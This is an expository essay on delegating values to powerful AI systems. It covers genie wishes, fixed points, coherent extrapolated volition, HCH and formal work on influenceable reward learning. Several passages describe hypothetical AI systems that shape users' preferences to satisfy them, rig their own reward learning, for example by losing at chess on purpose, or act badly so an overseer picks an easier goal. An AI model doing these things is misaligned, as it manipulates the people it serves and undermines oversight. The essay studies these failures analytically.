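| Imagination | Calm | Neither |
| Imagination | Imagination | Imagination only |

A procedure is a fixed point if the self it produces would choose that same procedure. The top row has two fixed points, and the genie has no reason to use one rather than the other. The middle row has none, because each self sends the genie to the other, so the genie goes back and forth forever. The bottom row has exactly one, but Carlsmith objects that a procedure can become a fixed point too easily for this to count as success. A hypnotist could make someone love paperclips above all else and believe that hypnosis had opened their eyes. If we add hypnosis to the candidates and leave the other choices unchanged, it becomes a fixed point in every row, and the only one in the middle row.

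One could instead have further selves check the result. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing every step. But he could also have imagined a hundred copies, a billion years, or reviewers for the reviewers. Wherever he stops, he can ask whether a longer process would have found a mistake. In practice we stop because time runs out, but that doesn't justify a stopping point when the process is supposed to define the right answer.

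The improved self might say, "Ask a wiser one." If each wiser self says the same, and there is always a wiser one, the question is never answered. If there is nobody wiser, the last self can ask only itself. Suppose it believes that it should do whatever it would do with full information. It already has full information, so it has to predict its own choice before making it. It can simply choose, since whatever it chooses will be right, but its belief doesn't help it decide.

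Partial deference would stop the chain from continuing without an answer, as it did with the diners. Suppose each self gives half the weight to its own score and half to the next one's final score. If the first improved self scores the garden at 10, the second at 6 and all later ones at 4, the first one's final score is 5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5. If each gives 99% of the weight to the next, the first one's final score is about 4.1. This assumes that we can compare the scores of selves with different values, which Broome's argument gives us reason to doubt. Somebody also has to choose the weight, which determines how much the wisest selves count.

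The improved self could also say, "Do not idealise me." This sounds like Achilles's wish, but it has a consistent interpretation. If the improved self has authority over what the wisher should get, we must accept its answer, which means it has no authority. If it has no authority, we can ignore its answer without contradiction, so the genie has to go back to the actual wisher. If the wisher also likes gardens, the genie can act on that. But if the wisher wants only what their improved self would want, the two defer to each other.

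The answer may be less sweeping than it sounds. A teacher who tells a student to choose her own essay topic still keeps some authority over the student. Similarly, an adviser might think the wisher's present taste is a good enough guide to gardens but still want to overrule it about poisoned beer.

A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self could turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to obey that self. What he would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. But a wisher who has told the genie to grant whatever their idealised self wants can't do this unless they kept a veto, and they would have to use that veto with their present values, including their spite.

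## When granting the wish changes what is wanted

Instead of appealing to a hypothetical self, a wisher can say, "Give me whatever I will be most glad of." This refers to the wisher's actual future self, who can report next year whether they are glad. But the genie can grant this wish by handing over a broken lamp and altering the wisher's tastes until nothing could please them more.

A wish is *self-fulfilling* if granting it creates the desire that determines what would satisfy it. The guest who had to take the seat she would want once she was in it ended up by the window, because sitting down didn't change her tastes. A host who could change her tastes could make her want whichever chair she sat in, so any chair would be a fixed point. In the same way, the genie can make the wisher glad of the garden, the gold or the lamp, so any of the three would satisfy the wish. The wisher has a ground,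 a definite liking for gardens, but the wish doesn't refer to it.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that seems to serve a user's wishes while shaping them towards its own ends. A genie could also shape wishes without having selfish ends. If gardens are hard to make and broken lamps are easy to supply, a genie that only wants the wisher to be glad may find it easiest to make the wisher like broken lamps. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that once people's preferences depend on how a system operates, satisfying their revealed preferences shapes those preferences instead of serving them. That seems too strong, since a good piano teacher shapes a student's preferences while also serving them.

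### Three policies and two scores

Suppose a wisher likes simple tunes. The genie could give them a music box, which suits their current tastes. It could alter those tastes so that a dripping tap delights them. Or it could arrange years of piano lessons, after which they would love music that now bores them.

| Policy | Score by present values | Score by later values |
|---|---|---|
| Music box (pursue the present aim) | 8 | 8 |
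| Dripping tap (alter the wisher's tastes) | 0 | 10 |
| Piano lessons (educate the wisher) | 5 | 9 |

The later values are the ones the wisher will have if the genie follows that policy. A genie that goes by later values supplies the tap, while one that goes by present values rejects the tap but also rejects the lessons, and gives the wisher a music box.

Mixing the two scores helps very little. If present values have weight *w* and later values have weight 1 − *w*, the music box scores 8, the tap 10 − 10*w* and the lessons 9 − 4*w*. The lessons win only if *w* is between 1/6 and 1/4, and it is hard to see why anyone would choose such a weight except to get this answer. Broome's doubts about comparing scores across different values apply here too, since the lessons cannot win at any weight if we double the tap-lover's score to 20.

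No choice of weight would distinguish education from manipulation. Suppose another wisher could join a club that flatters its recruits until they can't bear to be anywhere else. The wisher scores this at 5 now, because the company sounds pleasant, and will score it at 9 as a member. The piano lessons got the same scores, so a rule that uses only the scores must treat the club and the lessons alike.

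Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, make this point with two mathematically identical cases. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He currently scores each showing at −100 and each time the system does nothing at 10. But a showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores showings at 100 and doing nothing at −100. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. After a nudge, she is full of energy and wants the nudges, even for times when she is tired. Her scores are the same as Bob's.

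Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. No formula that takes only the scores as input can do both. One could object that the scores leave out something relevant, such as how the system changes each person's mind. Carroll and colleagues accept the objection, but think that including everything relevant would be very hard in practice.

### "My actual present values"

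The wisher could instead say, "Grant what my actual present values favour." Philosophers call an expression *rigid* if it picks out the same thing in every hypothetical situation. "My actual present values" is rigid because it always refers to the values the wisher has when making the wish, whereas "whatever values I have" refers to different values once the genie has altered the wisher. The tap therefore scores 0 however much the wisher comes to love it, so the genie gains nothing by making them love it.

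*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise whatever reward is written in an envelope. The agent can't change its instructions if they refer to what somebody wrote an hour ago, but if they refer to what will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write the reward itself. Similarly, a genie asked for whatever will make the wisher glad can change what that is, but it can't change what the wisher already values at the time of the wish.

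But the rigid wording removes only one of the genie's reasons for altering the wisher. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An assistant that follows his original values will encourage him anyway, and will keep encouraging him when he is miserable. So the system changes his values to satisfy the old ones, and there is no limit to how bad this could be for the person he becomes.

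The rigid wording also preserves mistakes. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his values, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he stops believing them anyway, it will push him back toward them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Recording his values again every year might not help, because the system may have kept them from changing in the meantime. In another of their examples, a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's values while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even if he would have come to question them.

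The time of the recording also matters because methods for learning what people want pick up their moods, hunger and false beliefs as well. A genie that examined the wisher just before lunch might mistake temporary hunger for a lasting desire and supply food forever.

The wisher could add, "and don't alter my values." This would protect them from the tap, but would also rule out the piano lessons. It might even forbid the genie from telling them anything that could change their mind.

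### Learning what someone wants while acting on it

The genie is in a similar position to an AI agent that has to learn its goal while pursuing it. Armstrong and colleagues ask when such an agent can steer what it learns. The agent acts and observes a fixed number of times, which produces a history *h*. A reward function *R* scores complete histories. A learning process ρ gives the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) that *R* is the right reward function after history *h*. The agent tries to score well by whichever reward function it ends up with, and its actions help determine which one that is.

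The main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer determines which career is right. The child gets a reward of 10 for being a banker if banking is right, but only 1 for being a doctor if medicine is right. The child therefore has a reason to hope the parent says "banker".

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment it is in. Let μ stand for a possible environment, ξ for the agent's prior beliefs about environments, and η for a rule that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some η such that, for every *R* and *h*,

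P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(*R* | η, μ) · P(μ | *h*, ξ)

where the sum is over all the environments.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it should expect to learn. After each history, we can average the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point on, the expected value of this average is the same whatever the agent plans to do. The child's process can be of either kind or neither, depending on what the child believes about the parents.

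| What the parents will say | Kind of process | What the child's choice of parent does |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Any of the four pairs of answers, all equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career when they disagree, but the odds are even either way |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career, as the child knows |

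Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. As a partial converse, the main theorem shows that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart. The counterpart may need a larger set of possible environments, but it predicts the same observations, has the same average reward function after every history, and leads to the same best behaviour.

The theorem does not ensure that an agent pursues the goal its designers intended. In another of the paper's examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent may swap the reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps them and does that. By the theorem, it would do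 the same under some uninfluenceable process. Under that process, the agent learns only facts about the environment, but they are facts about a strange goal that nobody intended.

Riggable processes are worse. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions that preserves weighted averages would make the agent choose a policy that is sure to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, because being a banker would still earn 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 for being a doctor.

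They also trained simple agents to find a pile of money or a stethoscope on a small grid, with the parents standing nearby and a small penalty for each step. The standard agent could learn from either parent. The other agent took the correct goal to be whatever the mother would say if asked, whether or not it asked her. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent walked over to hear her say it and scored 9.5, while the other went straight to the money and scored 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided them and took the money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, which treated the question as still open, but −0.1 by the correct goal. The other agent fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

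The better agent uses a repair that works for any learning process. In the envelope example, we would tell the agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written. A wisher could ask for what they would have wanted next year if they had never met the genie. Their values could then develop in the ordinary way, and the genie would have no reason to interfere with them. But if they would never have taken up the piano by themselves, they lose the benefit of a genie that could have taught them.

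Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic drawback. If people can modify a process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, they have to settle a great deal in advance, including the definitions of "asking" and "parent". A wisher who expects to make mistakes might prefer to keep the power to correct them, even though the genie could then try to influence the corrections.

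### Eight answers about whose values count

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows all the values a person could come to have, and ask which of them it should satisfy. Their model extends the *Markov decision process*, a standard description of an agent that chooses actions in a changing world. In the usual version, a single reward function scores every step. In theirs, each action can change both the state of the world *s* and the person's state of mind θ. Each θ has its own reward function *R*θ, which can score any step, including those where the person is in a different state of mind. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's and Diana's cases are both normatively ambiguous.

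The table compares eight notions of what it means for a system to be aligned with a person. It gives results for Bob, Derek and clickbait, which pleases readers now but makes them distrust later recommendations.

| Notion | Which values score each step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's values at that step | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps; leaves Derek alone |
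| Final reward | The person's values at the end | Converts Bob even if there is only one step; makes Derek a poet |
| Initial reward | The person's values at the start | Leaves Bob alone, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist; makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The values the person would have had without the system | Leaves Bob alone; makes Derek a poet and serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's values at that step, with a ban on changing how they develop | Avoids influence, but in most examples does nothing at all |
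| Myopic reward | The person's present values, looking only one step ahead | Leaves Bob alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist; makes Derek a poet and serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice; Derek's ambitious values still make him a poet |
| ParetoUD | All the values the person could come to have, each with a veto | Leaves Bob and Derek alone; often permits only inaction |

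The real-time result for Bob follows from his scores. Over two steps, converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing gives 20. Over three steps, converting him gives 100, while doing nothing gives 30. Carroll and colleagues generalize this to cases with two sets of values and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a system that looks far enough ahead will make the change if the person's average score afterward would be higher than the best average without it. But a short-sighted system isn't always safer, as the clickbait example shows.

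The paper's own proposal is Pareto-unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD). It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of values the person could come to have. It also rules out a policy if another is better by some of these values and worse by none. ParetoUD would stop the genie from supplying the tap if the present wisher, who scores the tap at 0, would rather the genie did nothing.

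However, the rule also gives a veto to people who will probably never exist. If the genie could make the wisher hate music, the music-hater would object to the music box and the lessons, so the genie could provide neither. A genie that can alter people in more ways may therefore do less for them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, similarly object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

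Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained on clicks resemble the real-time notion, and that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles the final one. They admit that their examples are simple and that these correspondences depend on simplifying assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some related evidence from a real preference model, a program that scores a chatbot's replies during training. The researchers wrote 360 prompts to elicit replies that could disempower the user, and had the preference model choose among several replies to each. The model sometimes chose a disempowering reply when a harmless one was available. The prompts weren't typical of real use, so this doesn't show how often such choices occur, and a disempowering reply doesn't necessarily change anyone's values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers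 populations whose norms change, rather than a single user.

### Approving the change

The wisher could require approval for any change to their values, instead of choosing whose values to satisfy. One version is the Physics Forums member's wish, which the genie may grant only in a way the wisher would approve if shown a preview. Its advantage over ranking by present values is that the wisher can approve something that isn't their favourite. If 5 is good enough, the wisher might approve the lessons but still reject the tap at 0.

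This depends on what the preview contains. If it only describes the lessons, it may leave out the pleasure of playing well. If it lets the wisher feel what each gift will be like, it has to give them the tap-lover's tastes temporarily, and anyone with those tastes will approve.

The genie could instead ask before each small change. Suppose it raises the wisher's liking for the tap from 0 to 10 in ten steps. At each step, the wisher thinks one more point hardly matters, and agrees. The original wisher would have refused all ten points at once, but the genie never proposed that. Requiring the original wisher to approve every step in advance would stop the genie, but it could also end the piano lessons in the third year, if a beginner can't see the point of what comes next.

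Rules about how a person's wants may be changed use information that the scores leave out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule that an AI system may influence people through "evidence, demonstration, well-reasoned argument" but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Such a rule can distinguish a piano teacher from a club that flatters its recruits, even though their scores are identical. It also explains why the genie may not rewire the wisher to love a tap.

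But much of education isn't argument. Kanwal and Tran mention Aristotle's view that moral education should shape desires through habit, and people learn to love difficult music partly by playing it every day. A strict rule might therefore forbid the lessons, while a lax one might let a genie choose whichever true arguments will have the effect it wants. Carlsmith's novel turned altruists into egoists in this way, without a single falsehood. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* also has a rule favouring presenting several perspectives and encouraging people to check things for themselves. This makes it harder to argue selectively, though somebody still has to choose the perspectives.

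Kanwal and Tran build on the model of Carroll and colleagues and try to turn such ideas into mathematical constraints. They treat preferences as having layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that satisfy certain conditions. One condition is *inner coherence*. At each time *t*, a number *D* measures how much the layers disagree, and the system has to keep the total

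*J* = Σ γ*ᵗ* · *D*

below a set limit, where γ is at most 1 and can give less weight to distant conflicts. Another is *reflective endorsement*, which limits how dissatisfied the person may be with the whole course of events when they look back on it at the end.

Neither condition rules out the tap. A wisher who loves only the tap has no conflict between their layers, at least after the alteration is complete, and looks back on the change with delight. (A similar problem arises if developers train an AI system to endorse its instructions and then ask whether it endorses them.) Kanwal and Tran also want to limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences and beliefs, and they describe their proposal as a starting point, not a complete theory.

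A limit on the size of the change would stop the genie from turning a music-lover into a tap-lover. But ten years of piano lessons may change a person more than a week of flattery does, so the limit could forbid the lessons and permit the flattery. The wisher could set a generous limit for teaching and allow no change from anything else. They would then have to tell the genie what counts as teaching, since the club might advertise its flattery as a course in self-esteem.

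## Indirect instructions written for AI systems

Someone who designs a powerful AI system has the wisher's problem. They could write a list of things for it to value, but the list would probably leave something out, as the list of exceptions did in the burning building example. They could instead write a procedure by which the system works out what to value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach *indirect normativity* in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives a typical example where the procedure refers to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. An instruction like this is a delegated wish, so it can fail in the same ways as the wishes of the diners and prisoners.

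### What humanity would wish for

Under Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), an AI system would start with a model of every living person's mind, predict what they would want if they were wiser and better informed, and act where their wishes agree. He summarises the procedure in one long sentence, which he calls poetic, and explains it clause by clause.

The first clauses describe the improvements. If Fred "knew more", he would ask for box B. If he "thought faster", he might drop his plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, because after another week's thought he would prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear.

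The system should also predict what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve. Fred says his reason is that Steve hurts others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so killing Steve is not part of his volition. This clause already relies on a wish, namely Fred's wish about his own character. Finally, the system should predict what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", because predicting what each person would become alone in a padded cell would leave out the good influence that people have on each other.

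Two more clauses deal with disagreement. The system should keep the options open if the predictions diverge because humanity has not yet made some important decision. When people's wishes conflict, it should consider how strong and how settled they are, so a firm preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky uses *spread* for how unpredictable a person's volition is, and *distance* for how hard that volition would be to explain to the person as they are now. Both should weaken a predicted "yes" much more than a predicted "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The system shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

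This rule would partly protect Carlsmith from the version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, because that version could not impose its ideal world merely because it wanted to. But if we listen carefully to its objections to a world of happy puppies, we may still give up that world.

### Extrapolated as we wish

In the final clauses, our volition is to be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The first means that Fred's volition should include only the desires he would want included. The second allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

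These clauses are circular if we apply them all at once. To find out what Fred would wish, we need to know how he wishes us to work it out, but that is also one of his wishes, so we have to work it out in the way he wishes. Let *W*(*E*) be the method that Fred would want us to use, according to method *E*. The clauses then require that *E* = *W*(*E*), which is true of any method that yields itself as the answer, including the hypnosis in Carlsmith's example.

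Yudkowsky avoids the loop by specifying an order. You first ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask the person who is wiser by that definition to define wisdom again. If the programmers supply a first method *E*₀, it yields *E*₁ = *W*(*E*₀), which yields *E*₂ = *W*(*E*₁), until perhaps some method yields itself. The order matters because you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, since you would need the definition before you could begin.

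The process is now grounded in people's minds as they are today. It also needs the programmers to supply a first method of extrapolation that already works tolerably well. Calling something a method of extrapolation does not make it one. Yudkowsky says we could give that name to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

The order ensures that each starting method leads to at most one end point, but different starting methods may lead to different end points. In this invented example, people would choose the following methods.

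| Method used to predict people's wishes | Method they would then choose |
|---|---|
| A year of solitary thought | Ten years of solitary thought |
| Ten years of solitary thought | Ten years of solitary thought |
| A year of discussion | Ten years of discussion |
| Ten years of discussion | Ten years of discussion |
| A year of prayer | A year of science |
| A year of science | A year of prayer |

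Programmers who start with solitary thought or discussion end with the same method they started with, but if they start with prayer or science, the process never ends.

Yudkowsky thinks several end points would be tolerable if they were all nice places to live, and remarks that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could also have a huge effect on the future. He suggests the system might survey the possible starting methods and end points to see if one stands out, perhaps by predicting what humane philosophers would think of them. But the system would need a method for making that prediction, so the result would still depend on its starting point.

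If people's wishes do not cohere, the system must not force an answer. Yudkowsky would let it try extrapolating by different amounts and in two different orders. If that fails, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and stop. He allows few alternatives because programmers could otherwise keep trying definitions until they found one that suited them. He would give them three attempts, the traditional number, and calculates that a choice among three gives them about 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), compared with four bits for a choice among sixteen.

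Another possible loop involves time. CEV is supposed to check whether anything we do now threatens what people will value later, but its own output will be one of the main influences on those later values. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still trying to find an order of evaluation that would prevent an infinite recursion. Armstrong and colleagues' repair would break the loop by referring to what people would have wanted if nobody had switched the system on, but the system might then protect things that people will no longer value once it exists.

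### When the output replaces the procedure

Yudkowsky wants to be able to get "a piece of code that humanity wants to run" from CEV. The result could be a list of values, but it could also be a better method of extrapolation, a legislature, a constitution or something else. He therefore describes CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure for finding out what solution we want.

This means the process can stop without reaching a fixed point. If people would choose a constitution that nobody can amend, the process stops because nobody asks them again. People who had lived under that constitution for fifty years might choose something quite different, but there would no longer be a procedure to act on their choice.

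Yudkowsky tries to avoid such irreversible steps at the start. He would have a system look for wishes that humanity shares rather than grant each person their own extrapolated wish, though the second might seem fairer. Humanity as a whole could later choose to switch to individual wishes, he argues, but separate individuals, each with authority only over their own affairs, could not jointly redesign the arrangement. Granting individual wishes would also require the programmers to decide in advance who counts as an individual. He prefers to start with the people alive now and let them decide whether to include, for example, chimpanzees.

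He changed his mind about compromise for a similar reason. In his first version, the system's influence always depended on how far people agreed. Two days later he objected that people can hardly get rid of a rule requiring compromise if they have to compromise to do so. He now thought a strong enough majority should be able to rewrite the whole procedure.

That power is dangerous. Yudkowsky calls it a real possibility that 80% of humanity would turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and would vote to exclude the other 20%, and he refuses to rule this out in advance. The new procedure would then consult only the selfish people, who would presumably approve of it, so the exclusion could become a fixed point. When a critic objected that some rights shouldn't depend on a vote, he answered that the system could learn about such rights only from people who believe in them. He guesses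 that humanity would adopt a bill of rights, perhaps even one that binds later generations who change their minds. But he won't write one himself, because he would expect at least three of any ten rights he listed to be wrong.

People might also turn out not to want anyone to act on their extrapolated wishes. This resembles the case of the idealised self who says, "Do not idealise me," except that CEV can respond by shutting down. Shutting down is an outcome, so it ends the chain of deference.

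As a further safeguard, Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted result and give a single yes or no. The programmers could turn the system off but not steer it. The Last Judge's reaction would not depend on the procedure, which helps if the procedure has gone wrong. But it also lets people today veto the future. He imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if this was where it led.

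CEV works only if people keep some views of their own. When asked whether he was pursuing the project because he simply wanted what everyone else wanted, Yudkowsky replied, "Where would be the base-case recursion?" If everybody wanted only what humanity's extrapolated volition wanted, they would be in the same position as Jerzak's diners. For the same reason, he doesn't want people to treat the system's verdicts as moral authorities. If they stopped thinking for themselves and asked their volition instead, the answer might eventually be that asking it was the only method they knew.

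### One person with plenty of time

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a simpler procedure that needs only one person. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he tried to specify a goal precisely enough to give a definite answer to what an AI system should do. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal in two steps. We make a mathematical model of a human brain, and then describe an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The goal is to maximise *U*, the utility function that the brain finally comes up with.

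This would define *U* even if nobody ran the model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count those primes, but *n* is still a particular number, and mathematicians can estimate it. The hope is that a powerful AI system could estimate *U* in the same way. Even a fairly weak system might work out that the person in the model would not want it to turn everybody into paperclips.

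The chain of deference stops at whatever the modelled person writes down. There is no clause about how they would wish us to extrapolate them, so the first loop in CEV doesn't arise. The system also has no reason to manipulate living people, because altering them would not change what the model implies. In the previous section's terms, the goal is uninfluenceable, at least as long as nothing in the model depends on the system's behaviour.

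But a clever person with centuries to spare might want help. Suppose they write, "Let *U* be whatever the AI system most wants." The system most wants to maximise *U*, so any utility function would satisfy this definition. Few people would write this after careful reflection, but they might do something more sensible with a similar effect, such as simulating the system under different versions of *U* and choosing the version with the best results. The system's behaviour would then affect its own goal, so it might behave well under an undemanding *U* and badly under the others to make the person choose the undemanding one.

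Forbidding the person to consult or simulate the system would break this loop, but they would then have to do all the thinking without its help. Even with a precise definition, they might also go mad, or become so strange that nobody today would want to trust them with the future. Christiano claimed only that this was, to his knowledge, the first precisely defined goal that wasn't obviously terrible. He didn't think it was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

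### A person who consults copies of themselves

Christiano later proposed a different way for one person to get help. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), he imagines a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name also contains itself. Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition he knew of a person's enlightened judgement, though he thought it had many problems.

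Let *A*(*q*) be the machine's answer to a question *q*, and let *H*(*q*, *A*) be what Hugh says when he can consult the machine. The definition requires that, for every question,

*A*(*q*) = *H*(*q*, *A*)

If Hugh knows the answer and doesn't use the machine, this is straightforward. If he instead passes every question to the machine and repeats its answer, then *H*(*q*, *A*) = *A*(*q*) and the definition reduces to *A*(*q*) = *A*(*q*), so every answer is a fixed point. One reader described this as an infinite tower that never does any work. If Hugh always gives the opposite of the machine's "yes" or "no", there is no fixed point.

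Another reader worried that there might be a "universal answer", a text so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives the same text as their own answer to every question. If the machine always returns this text, Hugh reads and repeats it, so the machine is imitating him correctly. This could happen even if Hugh isn't lazy. If he carefully divided a question into parts and asked the machine about each one, the first reply would be enough to convert him.

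Christiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions unless the questions are *well-founded*, meaning that every chain of questions ends. He added that if one of the solutions is bad, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't rely on a training method to find the right one on its own.

Dividing questions into easier ones would make them well-founded. In one reader's example, Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture. He can't prove it directly, but he sees how to prove it from three smaller results, A, B and C, so he asks the machine about each. The copy of Hugh who receives A may in turn need three smaller results, and so on until a copy receives a question he can answer alone. The proofs then pass back up, and each copy combines the ones he receives.

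This leads to a single answer because we can sort the questions into rounds, as Kripke sorted sentences, starting with those that Hugh answers without consulting anyone. The universal answer can no longer support itself, because the copies in the first round have no earlier answers to read. It could spread only if one of them thought of it independently.

It is hard to make sure that each question is easier than the one before. To find out A, Hugh may need B, which depends on C, which depends on A again. The reader who gave the example of the conjecture suggested that each copy could pass along a list of the questions asked so far, or a number showing how often the original question had been divided. A copy who found his own question on the list would know he was in a loop and could report that he had made no progress, which is more useful than asking again. These repairs depend on Hugh's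 habits as well as on the machine, because a Hugh who ignored the list would still build the tower.

Another repair is to limit the number of levels. Let level 0 be Hugh without the machine, level 1 be Hugh with access to level 0, and so on. Every level now has exactly one answer. If Hugh always passes the question on, every level gives the answer he would have given by himself, so the machine hasn't helped. If he is contrary and would say "yes" by himself, level 1 says "no", level 2 says "yes", and the answer changes with every level we add. His final answer then depends on whether we stop at an odd or an even level, which is an arbitrary choice.

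Even when HCH gives a single answer, that answer can improve on Hugh's own if his time and patience are limited, because the copies can do work that he couldn't. One reader pointed out that if Hugh consults the machine only about smaller questions and does the rest himself, he should get the same answer he would have reached alone, only faster. This is right if Hugh has unlimited time and patience. Another reader imagined ten levels of people who can each think for a day and ask ten questions of the level below. That adds up to 1,111,111,111 people, including the one at the top, and about three million years of work.

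Christiano guessed that a slightly stronger version of this arrangement might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he admitted most people were less optimistic. The reader who had asked replied that a day isn't even long enough to become fluent in calculus. This objection concerns Hugh's ability, but it also affects the repairs, because they require a problem to be divisible into pieces that one person can handle in a day. If the question is what a good life would be, each piece may be as hard as the whole.

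Nobody can build an infinite tower of exact copies, so Christiano defines versions that people could approximate. In one, a program predicts what a person would say after consulting that same program. This differs from trying to predict the ideal HCH's answers, because the program's mistakes become part of what the person reads. Christiano also sees a conflict between making such a system capable and making it reflect what the person wants. A guarded person, who refuses to read persuasive or unfamiliar arguments, is less likely to be misled but also gets less help. The universal answer would do little harm to a Hugh who accepted only short factual replies, but he might never solve anything difficult.

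### How much can an instruction leave open?

HCH and CEV leave more unspecified than Fred's wish for the box he would ask for if he knew where the diamond was. An instruction could leave even more unspecified, to the point where it had no content.

| Instruction | What it leaves open | What it still settles |
|---|---|---|
| "Carry my mother out alive and unhurt." | The means | The outcome |
| "Grant what I would wish for if I knew more." | The outcome | Whose wishes count, and how to improve them |
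| "Grant what I would wish for if you improved me as I would want." | The method of improvement | Whose wishes count, if there is a method to start with |
| "Grant what the right people would wish for." | Whose wishes count | That somebody's wishes count |
| "Follow the instruction I should have given you." | Everything | Nothing |

CEV is close to the third of these, and Christiano's 2012 proposal is close to the second. The last one is like the wish that Yudkowsky thought safe only if the genie shares all of the wisher's standards. A system that valued broken lamps could follow that instruction just as faithfully by its own standards.

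Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a related problem for systems that learn what to value. A system can judge an ordinary goal by whether it serves a further goal, but a final value serves no further goal. The system therefore seems to need a background standard to judge one supposedly final value against another. In the table, the first four instructions provide at least part of this standard, but the last provides none, so the system has to supply its own.

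Besides values, an AI system needs a *decision theory*, an account of which action is best given what the system values and believes. Designers might want to delegate the choice of this theory too, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers whether they could leave it to the system. An intelligent system has reasons to correct its mistakes, so one might expect it to replace a bad theory with a good one.

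Their counterexample is *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they would cause. Suppose an agent and its exact copy must each choose whether to cooperate. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that one gets nothing and the other gets 3. The agent can't affect the copy's choice, so it treats the probability *p* that the copy cooperates as fixed. Its expected score is 2*p* if it cooperates and 2*p* + 1 if it refuses. Both therefore refuse and get 1 point each, although they were certain to choose alike and could have had 2 each by cooperating.

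If an agent that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself before anyone copies it, it will become a cooperator, since the copy will then cooperate too. After the copying, it has no reason under the theory to make that change. In general, such an agent improves how it handles situations that begin after the rewrite but still does badly in those that began earlier.

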